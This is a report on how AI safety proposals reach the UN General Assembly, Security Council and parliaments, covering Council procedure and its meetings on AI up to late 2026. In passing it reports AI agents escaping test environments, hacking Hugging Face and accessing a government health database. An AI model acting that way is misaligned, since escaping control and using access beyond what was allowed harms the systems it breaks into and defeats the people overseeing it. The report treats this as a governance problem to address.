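# AI safety proposals before the UN General Assembly, the Security Council and national parliaments

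## What these bodies can decide about AI

An AI safety proposal is a request for states to act on loss of control over AI, on its catastrophic misuse, or on the testing, monitoring and pace of development of advanced models. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Since 2023, scientists, company heads, campaigners and governments have taken such requests to the United Nations General Assembly, the Security Council, national parliaments and direct talks between governments. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate of September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

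What each venue can do with a request differs a great deal, and so does what the requests ask for.

### Types of proposal

Most proposals belong to one of four types, though some combine them.

**Common testing standards.** Governments would agree which dangerous abilities developers must test for, how to run the tests and what result should hold back a release. This requires relatively little of states, since even rivals may want comparable measurements. Access is harder to arrange, because developers must let outsiders test models before release. If a standard sets no failing mark, the developer still decides whether to release.

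**Incident notification.** One government would warn another, or a central office, of a serious AI incident. The Center on International Cooperation recounts that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by the American company OpenAI broke out of its test environments and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Notification rules are meant for cases like this, where the developer is in one country and the damage is in another. The parties must first agree on what counts as an incident, and a government that reports one also exposes a weakness of its own or of its companies.

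Under a **prohibition**, states would rule out a use or behaviour of AI outright. Campaigners call this a red line. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, telling ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future". That is a prohibition in form, though it concerns weapons rather than frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A ban on a behaviour, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, is harder to write than a ban on a use, because people choose a use but perhaps nobody chose the behaviour. In practice, the ban has to become a duty on the developer to prevent the behaviour.

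**Slowing or pausing development.** States would limit how fast developers build more capable models, or stop them until some condition is met. When leaders at the UN called for pacing AI development in September 2026, *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the calls and pressed for practical solutions. A state that slows alone expects to lose ground, so each wants proof that the others have slowed too. President Trump told the Assembly that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there (CNews, *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026). To accept such a proposal, the leading state would have to give up some of its lead.

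### The General Assembly

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly. Under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to states or to the Security Council. Articles 11 and 14 extend this to peace and security and to any situation likely to impair the general welfare, so AI safety falls well within its remit. Its recommendations are not legally binding, however large the majority.

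The Assembly passed its first two AI resolutions by consensus in March and July 2024, and neither is binding, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *soft law* entry attributes the lack of obligation in many UN texts to the vague terms that states choose in order to agree, and adds that a precise recommendation can have an effect without the force of law. A proposal may therefore be more useful if it makes a specific request that some states dislike than a general one that all accept.

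The General Assembly can make binding decisions about the UN's internal affairs. It can initiate studies (Article 13) and create subsidiary bodies (Article 22). It also approves the budget and sets each member's share of the expenses (Article 17). The budget is the clearest case in which an Assembly vote costs a state something. Under Article 19, a member whose arrears reach two full years of contributions loses its vote, unless the Assembly accepts that it could not pay. In August 2025 the Assembly used its power to create a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular global dialogue on AI governance, as reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. This did not require governments to change their laws or companies to do anything.

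Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly must refer any security question that needs action to the Security Council (Article 11). It may not make recommendations on a dispute or situation the Council is dealing with unless the Council asks (Article 12). Article 2 bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through Council enforcement measures. A government can cite that article to argue that regulating its AI companies is a domestic matter.

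### The Security Council

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Article 24 gives the Council primary responsibility for peace and security, and in Article 25 all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. A substantive decision needs nine votes under Article 27, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it.

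If the Council determines under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists, Article 41 allows it to order measures short of force, including a complete or partial break in economic relations and communications. These articles are not limited to threats from armies, so in principle the Council could oblige every state to control who trains certain models. It took a similar step on weapons of mass destruction with resolution 1540 in 2004. Security Council Report's *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008) describes the debate on that resolution, in which the British delegate spoke of a binding requirement on states to establish controls and the American delegate stressed that the text was not about enforcement.

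Not every Security Council text is binding, and lawyers disagree about which ones are. On the strict reading, only resolutions under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to the peace and includes Articles 39 and 41, create obligations. The International Court of Justice took a wider view in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. It reasoned that Article 25 would be superfluous if it covered only enforcement decisions, because Articles 48 and 49 already make those binding. France and the United Kingdom rejected that conclusion in the Council's debates. Security Council Report, an organisation that tracks the Council's work, finds the Court's view better supported by the Charter's drafting history and by practice, and the research service of the German Bundestag reached the same conclusion.

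The dispute matters for AI because some members might accept a duty while refusing to call AI a threat to the peace. The Council faced a similar problem in 2006, when China and Russia did not want a resolution on North Korea's missiles to invoke Chapter VII. It left the chapter out and wrote that it "demands" and "requires" certain steps, and the British and Japanese delegates both called the resolution binding. A permanent member can veto such a resolution whether or not it invokes Chapter VII.

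Under any chapter of the UN Charter, whether a Security Council resolution is binding depends largely on its verbs. "Decides" signals an obligation, "urges" and "invites" do not, and "calls upon" is often unclear. Drafters who want certainty include a finding of a threat, the words "acting under Chapter VII" and the verb "decides". The Council does not impose obligations through presidential statements, which are formal texts that all 15 members must agree to. It is uncertain how far even a binding resolution applies to individuals and other non-state actors. A Council decision would normally affect an AI company only once the company's own government had turned it into domestic law.

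The Security Council can bind states, unlike the General Assembly, but its members disagree about what role it should have on AI. Some want it to keep up with the dangers AI poses, while others prefer to leave the subject to the Assembly and specialised forums, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Latvia's ambassador, whose country chaired the Council in November 2026, said that the Council did not intend to write global AI rules and that this remained the Assembly's task, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*.

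### Parliaments and direct talks

A national parliament has direct authority over the companies in its jurisdiction. It can require a developer to test a model, set a fine for failing to do so and fund a regulator to check compliance. Its committees can question ministers and, in many countries, summon company heads. Many constitutions also require its approval before the government ratifies a treaty. A parliament can regulate how a frontier developer builds models if that developer is in its country. Otherwise, it can mostly just set conditions for selling or using the models there.

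Governments can also negotiate about AI without any of these bodies. Article 33 of the United Nations Charter lists negotiation first among the peaceful means of settling disputes, but governments need neither a dispute nor the UN's permission to negotiate. Each side must agree to the outcome, so each can stop the talks, but two governments whose companies build the strongest models can settle matters that 193 states could not. They may conclude a legally binding treaty or a political understanding, which lasts as long as both find it useful. If a treaty conflicts with a duty under the Charter, the Charter duty prevails under Article 103.

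| Venue | Who can put a matter forward | What majority decides | Who can block | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Any member state; the Security Council | A majority of members present and voting; two thirds on important questions, including peace and security recommendations and the budget | No single state; more than a third of those voting, where the two-thirds rule applies | Not on states' conduct; yes on the UN's budget and its own bodies |
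| Security Council | Any UN member can bring a dispute or situation to it; Council members negotiate the text | Nine of 15 votes | Any of the five permanent members, except on procedure; any seven members who withhold their votes | Yes, on all UN members, where the Council decides rather than recommends |
| National parliament | Usually the government or members of parliament; rules vary by country | Usually a simple majority; sometimes more for treaties | Depending on the constitution, the governing majority, a second chamber, a head of state or the courts | Laws do, within the state's jurisdiction; hearings and reports do not |
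| Direct talks | Any government willing to approach another | None: every party must agree | Any party; often its parliament, if the result is a treaty | A treaty in force does; a political understanding does not |

### Kinds of result

"The UN acted on AI" can mean anything from a speech to a sanction. Such claims are clearer when they distinguish six kinds of result: statements on the record, further meetings, a standing body, funding, a binding duty and changed conduct.

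In a hypothetical case, a scientist asks a meeting of governments to make AI developers report, within three days, any system that escapes its test environment. A minister endorses the idea, and her speech is printed in the official record. Governments agree to meet again in the spring to discuss it. The Assembly then creates a standing office to receive the reports, and next year's budget pays for six staff. A parliament passes a law with the three-day deadline, which is binding on developers in that country. Conduct changes only when a system escapes and its developer reports an incident it would otherwise have kept to itself.

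These results may come in a different order, and none guarantees the next. A company may start reporting voluntarily after the speech, before any law exists. An office may open without staff, and a developer may ignore the deadline. The Council's presidential statement of October 2024, in which members committed to considering scientific advances more systematically, counts as words on the record. All 15 members had to agree to it, which gives it more weight but does not create a duty.

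### Sequence and cause

If a scientist speaks in March and parliament passes a law in November, the speech may have led to the law, but the order of events fits other explanations just as well.

Governments may have already agreed to a proposal before a speaker calls for it. In September 2024 they agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a text on digital cooperation, to establish a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The Security Council held its second formal meeting on AI that December, and the General Assembly set the terms for the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. A speaker who had asked for a scientific panel at the December meeting could have claimed success eight months later, although governments had committed to it before the meeting.

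An outside event may also have prompted both the speech and the decision. A Council briefing on frontier AI and a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents both came in late September 2026. By then OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, and people inside the industry were among those calling for a slower pace. Those events could have led to either the briefing or the agreement without the other. A planned decision can also shape the speech, because the government that convenes a meeting helps choose who speaks and may pick someone who will argue for what it already plans to do.

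Better evidence that a presentation influenced a decision would be a distinctive phrase or number that appears in the presentation and then in a later draft, but not in earlier drafts. An official's dated account of changing position would also help, as would a comparison with similar parliaments that never heard the case. Such evidence is seldom public. Without it, a presentation that came before a decision may have contributed to it, but how much is unknown.

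### Timeline

- **18 July 2023:** The United Kingdom convenes the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI.
- **21 March 2024:** The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI, which the United States led.
- **22 September 2024:** Governments adopt the Global Digital Compact and commit themselves to a scientific panel and a global dialogue.
- **26 August 2025:** The Assembly creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
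- **23 September 2026:** France chairs a Council briefing on the risks of frontier AI.
- **Late September 2026:** The United States and China reach a narrow agreement on AI incidents.
- **24 November 2026:** Latvia holds a Council debate on conflict resolution and technological change.
- **25 November 2026:** An Assembly committee approves a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026); CNews identifies it as Russia's draft and expects the full Assembly to consider it in December 2026.

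## How to bring AI before the Security Council

Scientists and companies cannot call a meeting of the Security Council, so they need a government to do it for them. The most useful government is usually the one about to take over the Council presidency, because the president chairs the meetings and shapes the programme for one month. The presidency rotates among the 15 members in English alphabetical order, so it is easy to see who comes next. An elected member can expect to hold it once or twice in its term.

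### Finding a host

The United Kingdom, the United States, South Korea, France, Greece and Latvia each held the Council presidency when they convened a formal meeting on AI or new technologies. The presiding country often reserves one meeting, the signature event, for a subject it chooses. South Korea planned to use its signature event in September 2025 for AI, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and Latvia used its signature event in November 2026 for a debate on technology and conflict resolution. A proposer needs to reach the presiding country's mission in New York before it has chosen the subject.

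Past sponsorship is a fair guide to which governments might agree to sponsor a meeting on AI. In April 2025 Greece, France and South Korea held an Arria-formula meeting on AI, an informal gathering that Council members can convene without putting anything on the Council's agenda. South Korea chaired a formal meeting on AI in September 2025, France chaired another in September 2026, and Greece chaired one on emerging technologies and maritime security in October 2026. Armenia, Italy and the Netherlands co-sponsored the April 2025 meeting without seats on the Council, so governments outside it can also lend support.

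A proposer with an urgent concern does not have to wait for a friendly country to hold the Council presidency. Article 35 of the UN Charter lets any UN member bring a situation to the Council, and Article 99 gives the Secretary-General a similar power. A Council member can also request an unscheduled meeting, and the president may let that member speak first to explain why. A member can raise an issue more quietly under "Other matters" in the Council's closed consultations, preferably with a day's notice. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) recommends using such existing methods for serious cyber incidents and other technology-related threats when a formal discussion proves difficult. These methods suit an AI incident that has already happened better than a general warning.

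### The programme, the agenda item and the concept note

The incoming president drafts a programme of work for the month, discusses it with the other members and submits it to the Council for adoption. The programme has limited space. In the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), a guide to working methods known as Note 507, members agreed that presidencies should ordinarily plan no more than four days of business a week. Latvia also had to fit meetings on Ukraine and the Middle East, elections to the International Court of Justice and several peacekeeping mandates into its month as president, Yeni Şafak reported.

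AI usually comes up under the agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security", with the particular theme as a subtitle. This lets the host avoid an argument over whether AI deserves its own item. The drawback is that members do not need to schedule another meeting on AI to keep the item on the Council's list. The Council deletes an item after three calendar years without a formal meeting, unless a UN member asks to keep it, but it is unlikely to delete this one because it uses it for many other subjects.

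Before the meeting, the host circulates a concept note that sets out the purpose of the discussion and the questions it wants members to address. It normally does this in a letter to the Secretary-General, which the UN issues as a Council document. Governments use the note to prepare their speeches, so a proposer who wants an answer to a specific question should try to get it into the host's draft. Once the note is public, the meeting may be only a few days away.

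### Choosing a format

The choice of format determines who can speak and whether anyone outside the room will be able to quote them later.

| Format | Who may speak | Record | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open debate | Briefers, Council members and other UN members that ask to take part | Published verbatim record | Can adopt a text, but the Council may leave this to a later meeting |
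| Briefing | Briefers, then Council members | Published verbatim record | Can adopt a text, but the Council normally lists a separate meeting for this |
| Closed consultations | Council members and the UN officials who brief them | No official record | No formal decisions; members can discuss drafts and agree on lines for the press |
| Arria-formula meeting | Anyone the hosts invite | No official record | Nothing |
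| Informal expert group | Members' experts and their guests | No official record | Nothing, though it can prepare members for later talks |

An open debate is the best way to show that many governments share a concern, but it takes a long time. Under the UN Security Council's guidance, speakers should keep to five minutes and briefers to 15. Three briefers and 15 Council members would fill two hours before any other state spoke. A briefing is shorter and leaves more time for the experts. In an intermediate format, listed as a "debate", states outside the Council may ask to speak only if they have a direct or special interest.

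If the evidence is sensitive, the Council can hold a private meeting, which excludes the public and the press but still allows outside briefers and formal decisions. Closed consultations are less formal, and an outside scientist is unlikely to be admitted.

Arria-formula meetings are easier to arrange because the hosts choose the speakers and no other member can force a vote on them. Members have used these meetings for narrow subjects such as commercial spyware, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. They are a good place to try out a proposal and see which governments respond. Informal expert groups, like the one Greece and Latvia started in 2026, offer more continuity but attract less public attention.

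### Inviting speakers

Two of the Council's provisional rules of procedure govern outside participation in formal meetings. Under rule 37, UN members that do not sit on the Council may take part without a vote if the Council considers their interests specially affected or if they brought the matter to the Council. Under rule 39, the Council may invite UN officials and "other persons" whom it considers competent to provide information or other assistance. AI researchers, company heads and campaigners take part under rule 39.

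The Council applies a loose standard of competence to speakers. According to the Egyptian outlet El Balad, Greece lined up the journalist Fareed Zakaria, a UN official and the head of Greece's cybersecurity authority for the Council's October 2026 debate on technology and maritime security.

The president proposes the speakers, but the whole Council decides whether to invite them. Members normally settle objections in private beforehand. *Controversies increase over participation of non-Council Member States in Council meetings* (2024), Sievers and Daws's update to their handbook on Council procedure, finds that in some periods a single objection was enough to keep out a state from outside the Council, while in others it took several. Türkiye lost its place at a 2018 meeting on the Palestinian question because one permanent member objected. An excluded state can send its statement to the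 president in a letter and ask for it to be published as a UN document, though fewer people are likely to notice it.

If members cannot settle the matter privately, any of them can ask for a procedural vote. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, permanent members cannot veto a procedural decision, but it needs nine votes in favour, so abstaining on an invitation has the same effect as voting against it.

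The wording of the question put to a vote can also decide the outcome. *Rare rule 39 vote on inviting a briefer highlights question* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) gives an example from October 2020. Russia, then chairing the Council, proposed that José Bustani, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, brief members on Syria. The United Kingdom and five other members objected that he had left the organisation long before it dealt with Syria. The United Kingdom wanted a vote on the invitation, while China wanted a vote on the objection.

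The Council voted on the invitation, with three members in favour, six against and six abstaining, so Bustani could not speak. If the Council had voted instead on the objection to inviting him, and only the six opponents had supported it, the objection would have failed because it needed nine votes, and he could have spoken. Sievers and Daws consider the vote on the invitation the only valid one, because rule 39 requires a positive decision to invite. Russia's ambassador then read Bustani's remarks aloud in his own statement, so they entered the record anyway.

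Other contested votes have been close. In March 2018 a proposed meeting to hear the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights on Syria won eight votes, one short of the nine required. Another proposal that year, to hear the head of a fact-finding mission on Myanmar, won exactly nine despite Chinese and Russian objections. The margin was wider in July 2023, when 12 members supported Ukraine's request to speak at a meeting on Iran's nuclear programme. The host of an AI meeting would be wise to check that it has nine votes before proposing a speaker whom other members dislike.

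### South Korea's meeting of September 2025

South Korea's meeting on AI illustrates these steps. At the end of August 2025, Security Council Report listed it as a high-level briefing. Less than a week before the meeting, South Korea's ambassador wrote to the Secretary-General and enclosed a concept note, which the UN issued as document S/2025/593.

The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the Council's 10005th meeting, records how the session began. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, opened the meeting on 24 September, and the Council adopted the agenda, "Maintenance of international peace and security", with AI as the subtitle. Lee proposed inviting the listed speakers who had asked to take part under rules 37 and 39, and declared the matter settled when he heard no objection. He then drew attention to the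 concept note and gave the floor to the Secretary-General, António Guterres.

Guterres thanked South Korea for convening an open debate, so the format had apparently widened since the August forecast. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Yejin Choi of Stanford University spoke after him, and Lee then delivered South Korea's own statement. The president normally speaks last among Council members but may go first if nobody objects. The recording runs just over three hours, and the invitations took less than a minute.

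### The texts that can follow

A meeting produces a text only if someone drafts one. The state that leads the drafting is called the penholder. The presidency often takes this role for its own event, but any member may do so.

A resolution needs nine votes and no veto, while a presidential statement needs the agreement of all 15 members, so a single elected member can block a statement but not a resolution. If only one or two elected members object, a resolution may be easier to get, even though it is more powerful. If a permanent member is firmly opposed, neither will pass.

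Like a presidential statement, a press statement needs all 15 members to agree, but it carries less weight. It expresses the views of "the members of the Security Council", whereas a presidential statement is made on behalf of the Council as a body. The *Security Council Press Statement on Adoption of Revised Presidential Note 507 (S/2024/507)* is a typical example, in which members described and welcomed a change they had already made. After a serious AI incident, a press statement might be the quickest text for members to agree on.

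The presidency can also write a chair's summary on its own authority. For a March 2024 debate on the Council's working methods, Japan planned an analytical summary of the proposals and no formal outcome, according to Security Council Report's *Working Methods* (2024). A summary can include a proposal that some members would have removed from a negotiated text, but it does not commit any member to anything. Supporters who want to commit themselves can issue a joint statement, and states outside the Council may also sign it.

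### The dispute over competence

Before Greece's October 2026 debate, El Balad reported that Russia has reservations about a broad Council role on AI. According to Security Council Report, Russia is concerned, among other things, that the Council could pre-empt negotiations elsewhere, including those on autonomous weapons and information technology security. Even Latvia, which made AI a priority of its presidency, left global rules to the General Assembly.

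The legal case for some Council role is fairly strong. Security Council Report describes the UN Charter as technology-neutral, because its rules on peace and security deal with effects rather than particular tools. The International Court of Justice said the same of the rules on the use of force in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Article 34 of the Charter allows the Council to investigate any situation that might lead to international friction, and the Council has addressed public health emergencies as well as wars. Members have wide discretion over what counts as a threat to the peace, because that is mainly a political judgement.

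Supporters of a Council role can fit both loss of control and misuse into this framework. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and shut down hospitals in another country, the two governments could easily end up in the kind of dispute the Council exists to handle. An armed group using AI to develop a biological weapon would be an even clearer case. It is harder to decide what the Council should do about dangers that have not yet occurred. Security Council Report argues for early attention, since the risks of a new technology may not be fully visible until it is widely deployed, when they are harder to contain. A sceptic can answer that, without a specific situation to address, the Council would be writing general rules for an industry on behalf of 178 states that have no seat.

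Both camps could cite Guterres's speech at Latvia's debate on 24 November 2026. He warned the Council about AI in targeting and in nuclear command systems. But for cooperation on AI governance he pointed to the Assembly's Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted that cooperation to include common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify its risks.

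A proposer can divide requests the same way. A request about a cross-border incident, an armed group or a weapon fits the Council's mandate, and Russia would find it harder to dismiss as general regulation. A request for worldwide testing standards would immediately face the objection that the Council lacks competence, and probably has a better chance in the Assembly.

### Where this route goes wrong

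The most common disappointment is probably a well-attended debate with no planned text. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* argues that such debates still matter, because repeating the same principles across UN bodies can gradually build customary international law. That is possible, but custom depends on states acting consistently and believing that the law requires them to. Members who still disagree about the Council's role are some way from that. A proposer should ask the host at the start what text it wants and who will draft it. The host need not finish within its month, since the Council can adopt the outcome of an open debate later.

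A theme can also be too broad to lead to a decision. WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026) says Latvia's debate covered AI and autonomous and uncrewed technologies at every stage from early warning and mediation to peacekeeping and recovery. A single speaker, India's ambassador, discussed peacekeeping, autonomous weapons, misuse by terrorists and inequality between countries, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). Hosts may like broad themes because they attract speakers and give few members a reason to object. But governments can speak for hours on one without answering the same question. A narrower question, such as whether states should notify the Council when an AI system causes serious damage abroad, would give them something to accept or refuse.

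Even a focused discussion can lapse when the presidency changes. Technology stayed on the programme for three months in a row in late 2026, but France, Greece and Latvia each set a new theme. Elected members also take their priorities with them when their terms end.

A request for regular reports from the Secretary-General would help, because each report gives the Council a reason to return to the subject. Security Council Report says that efforts to secure such reports as a follow-up to the presidential statement of October 2024 failed. It suggests that members make voluntary commitments to continue discussing the subject, and that the Secretariat keep a document tracking the language they have already agreed on. Neither would oblige the next Council president to schedule a meeting, so a proposer should have a second member ready to host one before the first host's month as president begins.

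## What the Security Council's AI meetings have produced

Between July 2023 and November 2026 the Security Council held six formal meetings that dealt wholly or partly with AI. At these meetings, scientists and company heads asked for controls on advanced models, and the United States refused to accept a global system. The most concrete result so far is an informal expert group, which ten of the Council's 15 members launched in autumn 2026.

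| Date | Host and chair | Outside speakers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom; Foreign Secretary James Cleverly | Jack Clark, Zeng Yi | Opportunities and risks of AI |
| 19 December 2024 | United States; Secretary of State Antony Blinken | AI experts | AI and international security |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea; President Lee Jae Myung | Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi | AI and international security |
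| 23 September 2026 | France; Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Yoshua Bengio, Clément Delangue | Risks of frontier AI |
| 29 October 2026 | Greece; Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis | Announced: Fareed Zakaria and the head of Greece's cybersecurity authority | Emerging technologies and maritime security |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia; President Edgars Rinkēvičs (announced) | Announced: representatives of the technology sector | Conflict resolution and technological change |

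### Two early meetings and one text

Britain convened the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* reported that Cleverly called for urgent work on global governance. Members heard from António Guterres, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, who co-directed a Chinese-British research centre on AI ethics. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, China warned that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Brazil wanted the Council to stay ready for AI incidents without treating all of AI as a security matter.

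Albania and the United Arab Emirates held an Arria-formula meeting that December on AI's effect on hate speech and disinformation. A year later Blinken chaired the American meeting, where members and experts discussed AI's benefits and risks, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. Slovenia asked for briefings on AI so that members would respond to its risks within the Council's existing mandates.

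Neither formal meeting led to a text on AI. The Council's one separate text on technology is a presidential statement on science, technology and innovation from another meeting, in October 2024. Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Technologies* credits the statement to Switzerland. Members agreed that scientific fields are converging in ways that bring both promise and risk. Security Council Report's account of the statement includes nothing about testing AI models or losing control of them.

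Members removed the practical parts during the negotiations. Earlier drafts would have encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports on particular conflicts, and mentioned expert advice and partnerships with scientists. Members also dropped a reference to anticipating the effects of science as well as taking them into account. They agreed that science matters to security, but some resisted language that would have changed how the Council works.

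Estonia had run into similar trouble with cybersecurity in 2021. It consulted Council members on a draft presidential statement and found general support for the aims. But members disagreed over how international law applies to states' conduct online, and some worried about getting ahead of talks in the General Assembly, so Estonia gave up on the draft.

AI can also appear in Council texts on other subjects. Members have dealt with new technology longest in their work on terrorism, and in 2021 they recognised that such technology could be a "force multiplier" for peacekeeping. A passage on AI in a terrorism text, such as the presidential statement of 11 September 2026, would most likely concern how terrorists use it. Even if the statement went further, it would not be binding.

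### The first open debate, September 2025

On 4 April 2025, Greece, France and South Korea held the second Arria-formula meeting on AI. They wanted to know what practical steps the UN, including the Council, could take to support responsible use. The United Nations summary mentions regulation, non-proliferation and the diversion of military AI. That September, South Korea convened the Council's first open debate on AI. Bengio joined by video, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

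Bengio told members that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. He said scientists still did not know how to design systems that would always follow instructions and never harm anyone, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He warned of loss of control, malicious use in biological weapons and cyberattacks, and too much power in too few hands. He asked for far more research on safe AI and substantial government oversight. The Council was not the natural place to get either, because they require funding and national legislation respectively.

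Choi was concerned instead that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models. She wanted smaller systems that learn from less data and work well in more languages, which would let more people build AI. Bengio's proposal would put developers under closer supervision. Governments could do both, but the scientists did not give delegates one clear recommendation.

Some governments made requests that suited the Council better. Morocco suggested an approach like resolution 1540 for AI capabilities in the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. This was probably the request closest to a binding safety measure at these meetings, since resolution 1540 requires every state to set up controls. But Morocco was concerned about misuse, and such a resolution would need extra wording to cover a developer that loses control of its own model. Slovenia asked for regular briefings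 by the Secretary-General, and Somalia wanted the Council to monitor emerging threats. Poland's president thought the Council could take the lead on rules for AI in armed conflict.

Guterres repeated his call for a binding ban by 2026 on autonomous weapons that operate without human control. Global Issues reported that about 100 countries tried and failed to open negotiations on such a ban in Geneva in November 2026.

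The main disagreement was over international control of AI. The American delegate rejected any attempt by international bodies to centralise control and listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress. China wanted a consensus on global governance and asked the Council to give priority to misuse by terrorists and criminal networks. Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss AI as a broad theme at all.

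South Korea's debate did not lead to a Council text either. On 31 December 2025 Denmark, Greece, France and Slovenia issued a joint statement urging members to work together to anticipate, assess and address the risks of AI. In 2024 the negotiators had dropped the idea of anticipating risks, but this statement needed agreement from only four governments.

### France's meeting of September 2026

France convened its meeting while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Anthropic's head, Amodei, and OpenAI's head, Altman, had both already called for slower AI development, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). The programme included the heads of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into two months earlier.

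#### Amodei's proposals

Amodei made the most specific requests. He told the Council that misuse of AI models and loss of control over them were both serious enough for its attention, and he offered three suggestions, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

He wanted narrow agreements that every government could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. This is a sensible place to start, because hardly any government would defend using AI that way. But the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits these weapons, however they are made. A new agreement would add little unless it specified what states must require of AI developers. For example, each state could commit to stopping companies on its territory from releasing a model that gives an amateur working instructions for making a pathogen.

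Amodei also asked for evaluation systems that keep pace with AI development. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) describes this as working out how to verify what models can do. The ban depends on this verification, because if nobody can measure whether a model helps with biological weapons, no government can tell whether a rival's companies are keeping to the agreement.

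Finally, he proposed common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. As reported, the proposal did not specify which test results would stop a release or who would run the tests. Omitting these details, which governments would find the hardest to settle, makes the proposal easier for them to welcome but also harder to adopt.

Amodei also said that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to ensure that each technology it releases is safe. Anthropic itself would decide what is necessary, and no government can enforce the promise. But he made it publicly before the Council, so a regulator or parliamentary committee can later ask whether Anthropic has kept it. He added that managing these risks was too big a task for any one company.

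#### Altman and Bengio

Altman spoke more about who should make the rules than about particular rules. He warned that people could "lose control of the future to AI", and that AI systems could move faster than institutions, concentrate power in too few hands or make decisions that people no longer understand. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. He wanted democratic processes and accountable governments to shape them. Arab News also quoted him arguing that rival countries have come together before when faced with a powerful new technology.

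Altman's two worries can conflict. An international authority strong enough to keep AI under control would itself hold a great deal of power. If each government regulates alone, power stays more widely spread, but one careless government can put all the others at risk. In the reported parts of his speech, Altman did not say how to balance the two or make a request that a delegate could turn into a paragraph of a resolution.

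Bengio returned as co-chair of the General Assembly's Scientific Panel. He called the dangers "real and imminent" and described a threat that no Council member could contain alone. His warning was more urgent than in 2025, when he had spoken of what AI might do in five to ten years. Any delegate who suspected Amodei and Altman of exaggerating the power of their own products now heard a similar warning from a scientist who does not run a frontier AI company.

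#### Delangue's objection

Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that the biggest risk was the uneven spread of powerful AI, rather than powerful AI itself. He said attackers could have it while defenders did not, and a few companies and countries could leave everyone else behind. He therefore defended open-source models, which others can download and run themselves. He also objected to fear-based accounts of AI, especially those that treat it like a person or borrow images from science fiction, because he thought they led to bad decisions.

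He cited the attack on his own company as evidence. Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese AI model, he said, because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. This is good evidence that safety restrictions can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence for open models in general, since American companies could lift some restrictions for defenders they have vetted, and attackers can download open models too. A developer also cannot recall an open model once others have copied it, so a testing standard like Amodei's would have to apply before release. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models, because its platform exists to share them.

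His point about language is fair, since lurid descriptions can make a real risk easier to dismiss, but the plain facts of the attack are alarming without them.

Delangue also asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing AI incidents. Amodei's three suggestions, as reported, did not include incident notification. The directory of national contacts for serious cyber incidents, which governments launched in 2024, might help. By January 2026, 121 states had named a contact, according to Security Council Report. When Lebanon brought the remote detonation of communication devices to the Council in September 2024, Russia encouraged Lebanon to use the directory. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network causes a cyber incident, whatever its developer intended. A proposer could ask governments to use the directory for such cases before asking them to build something new.

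### The American and Chinese replies

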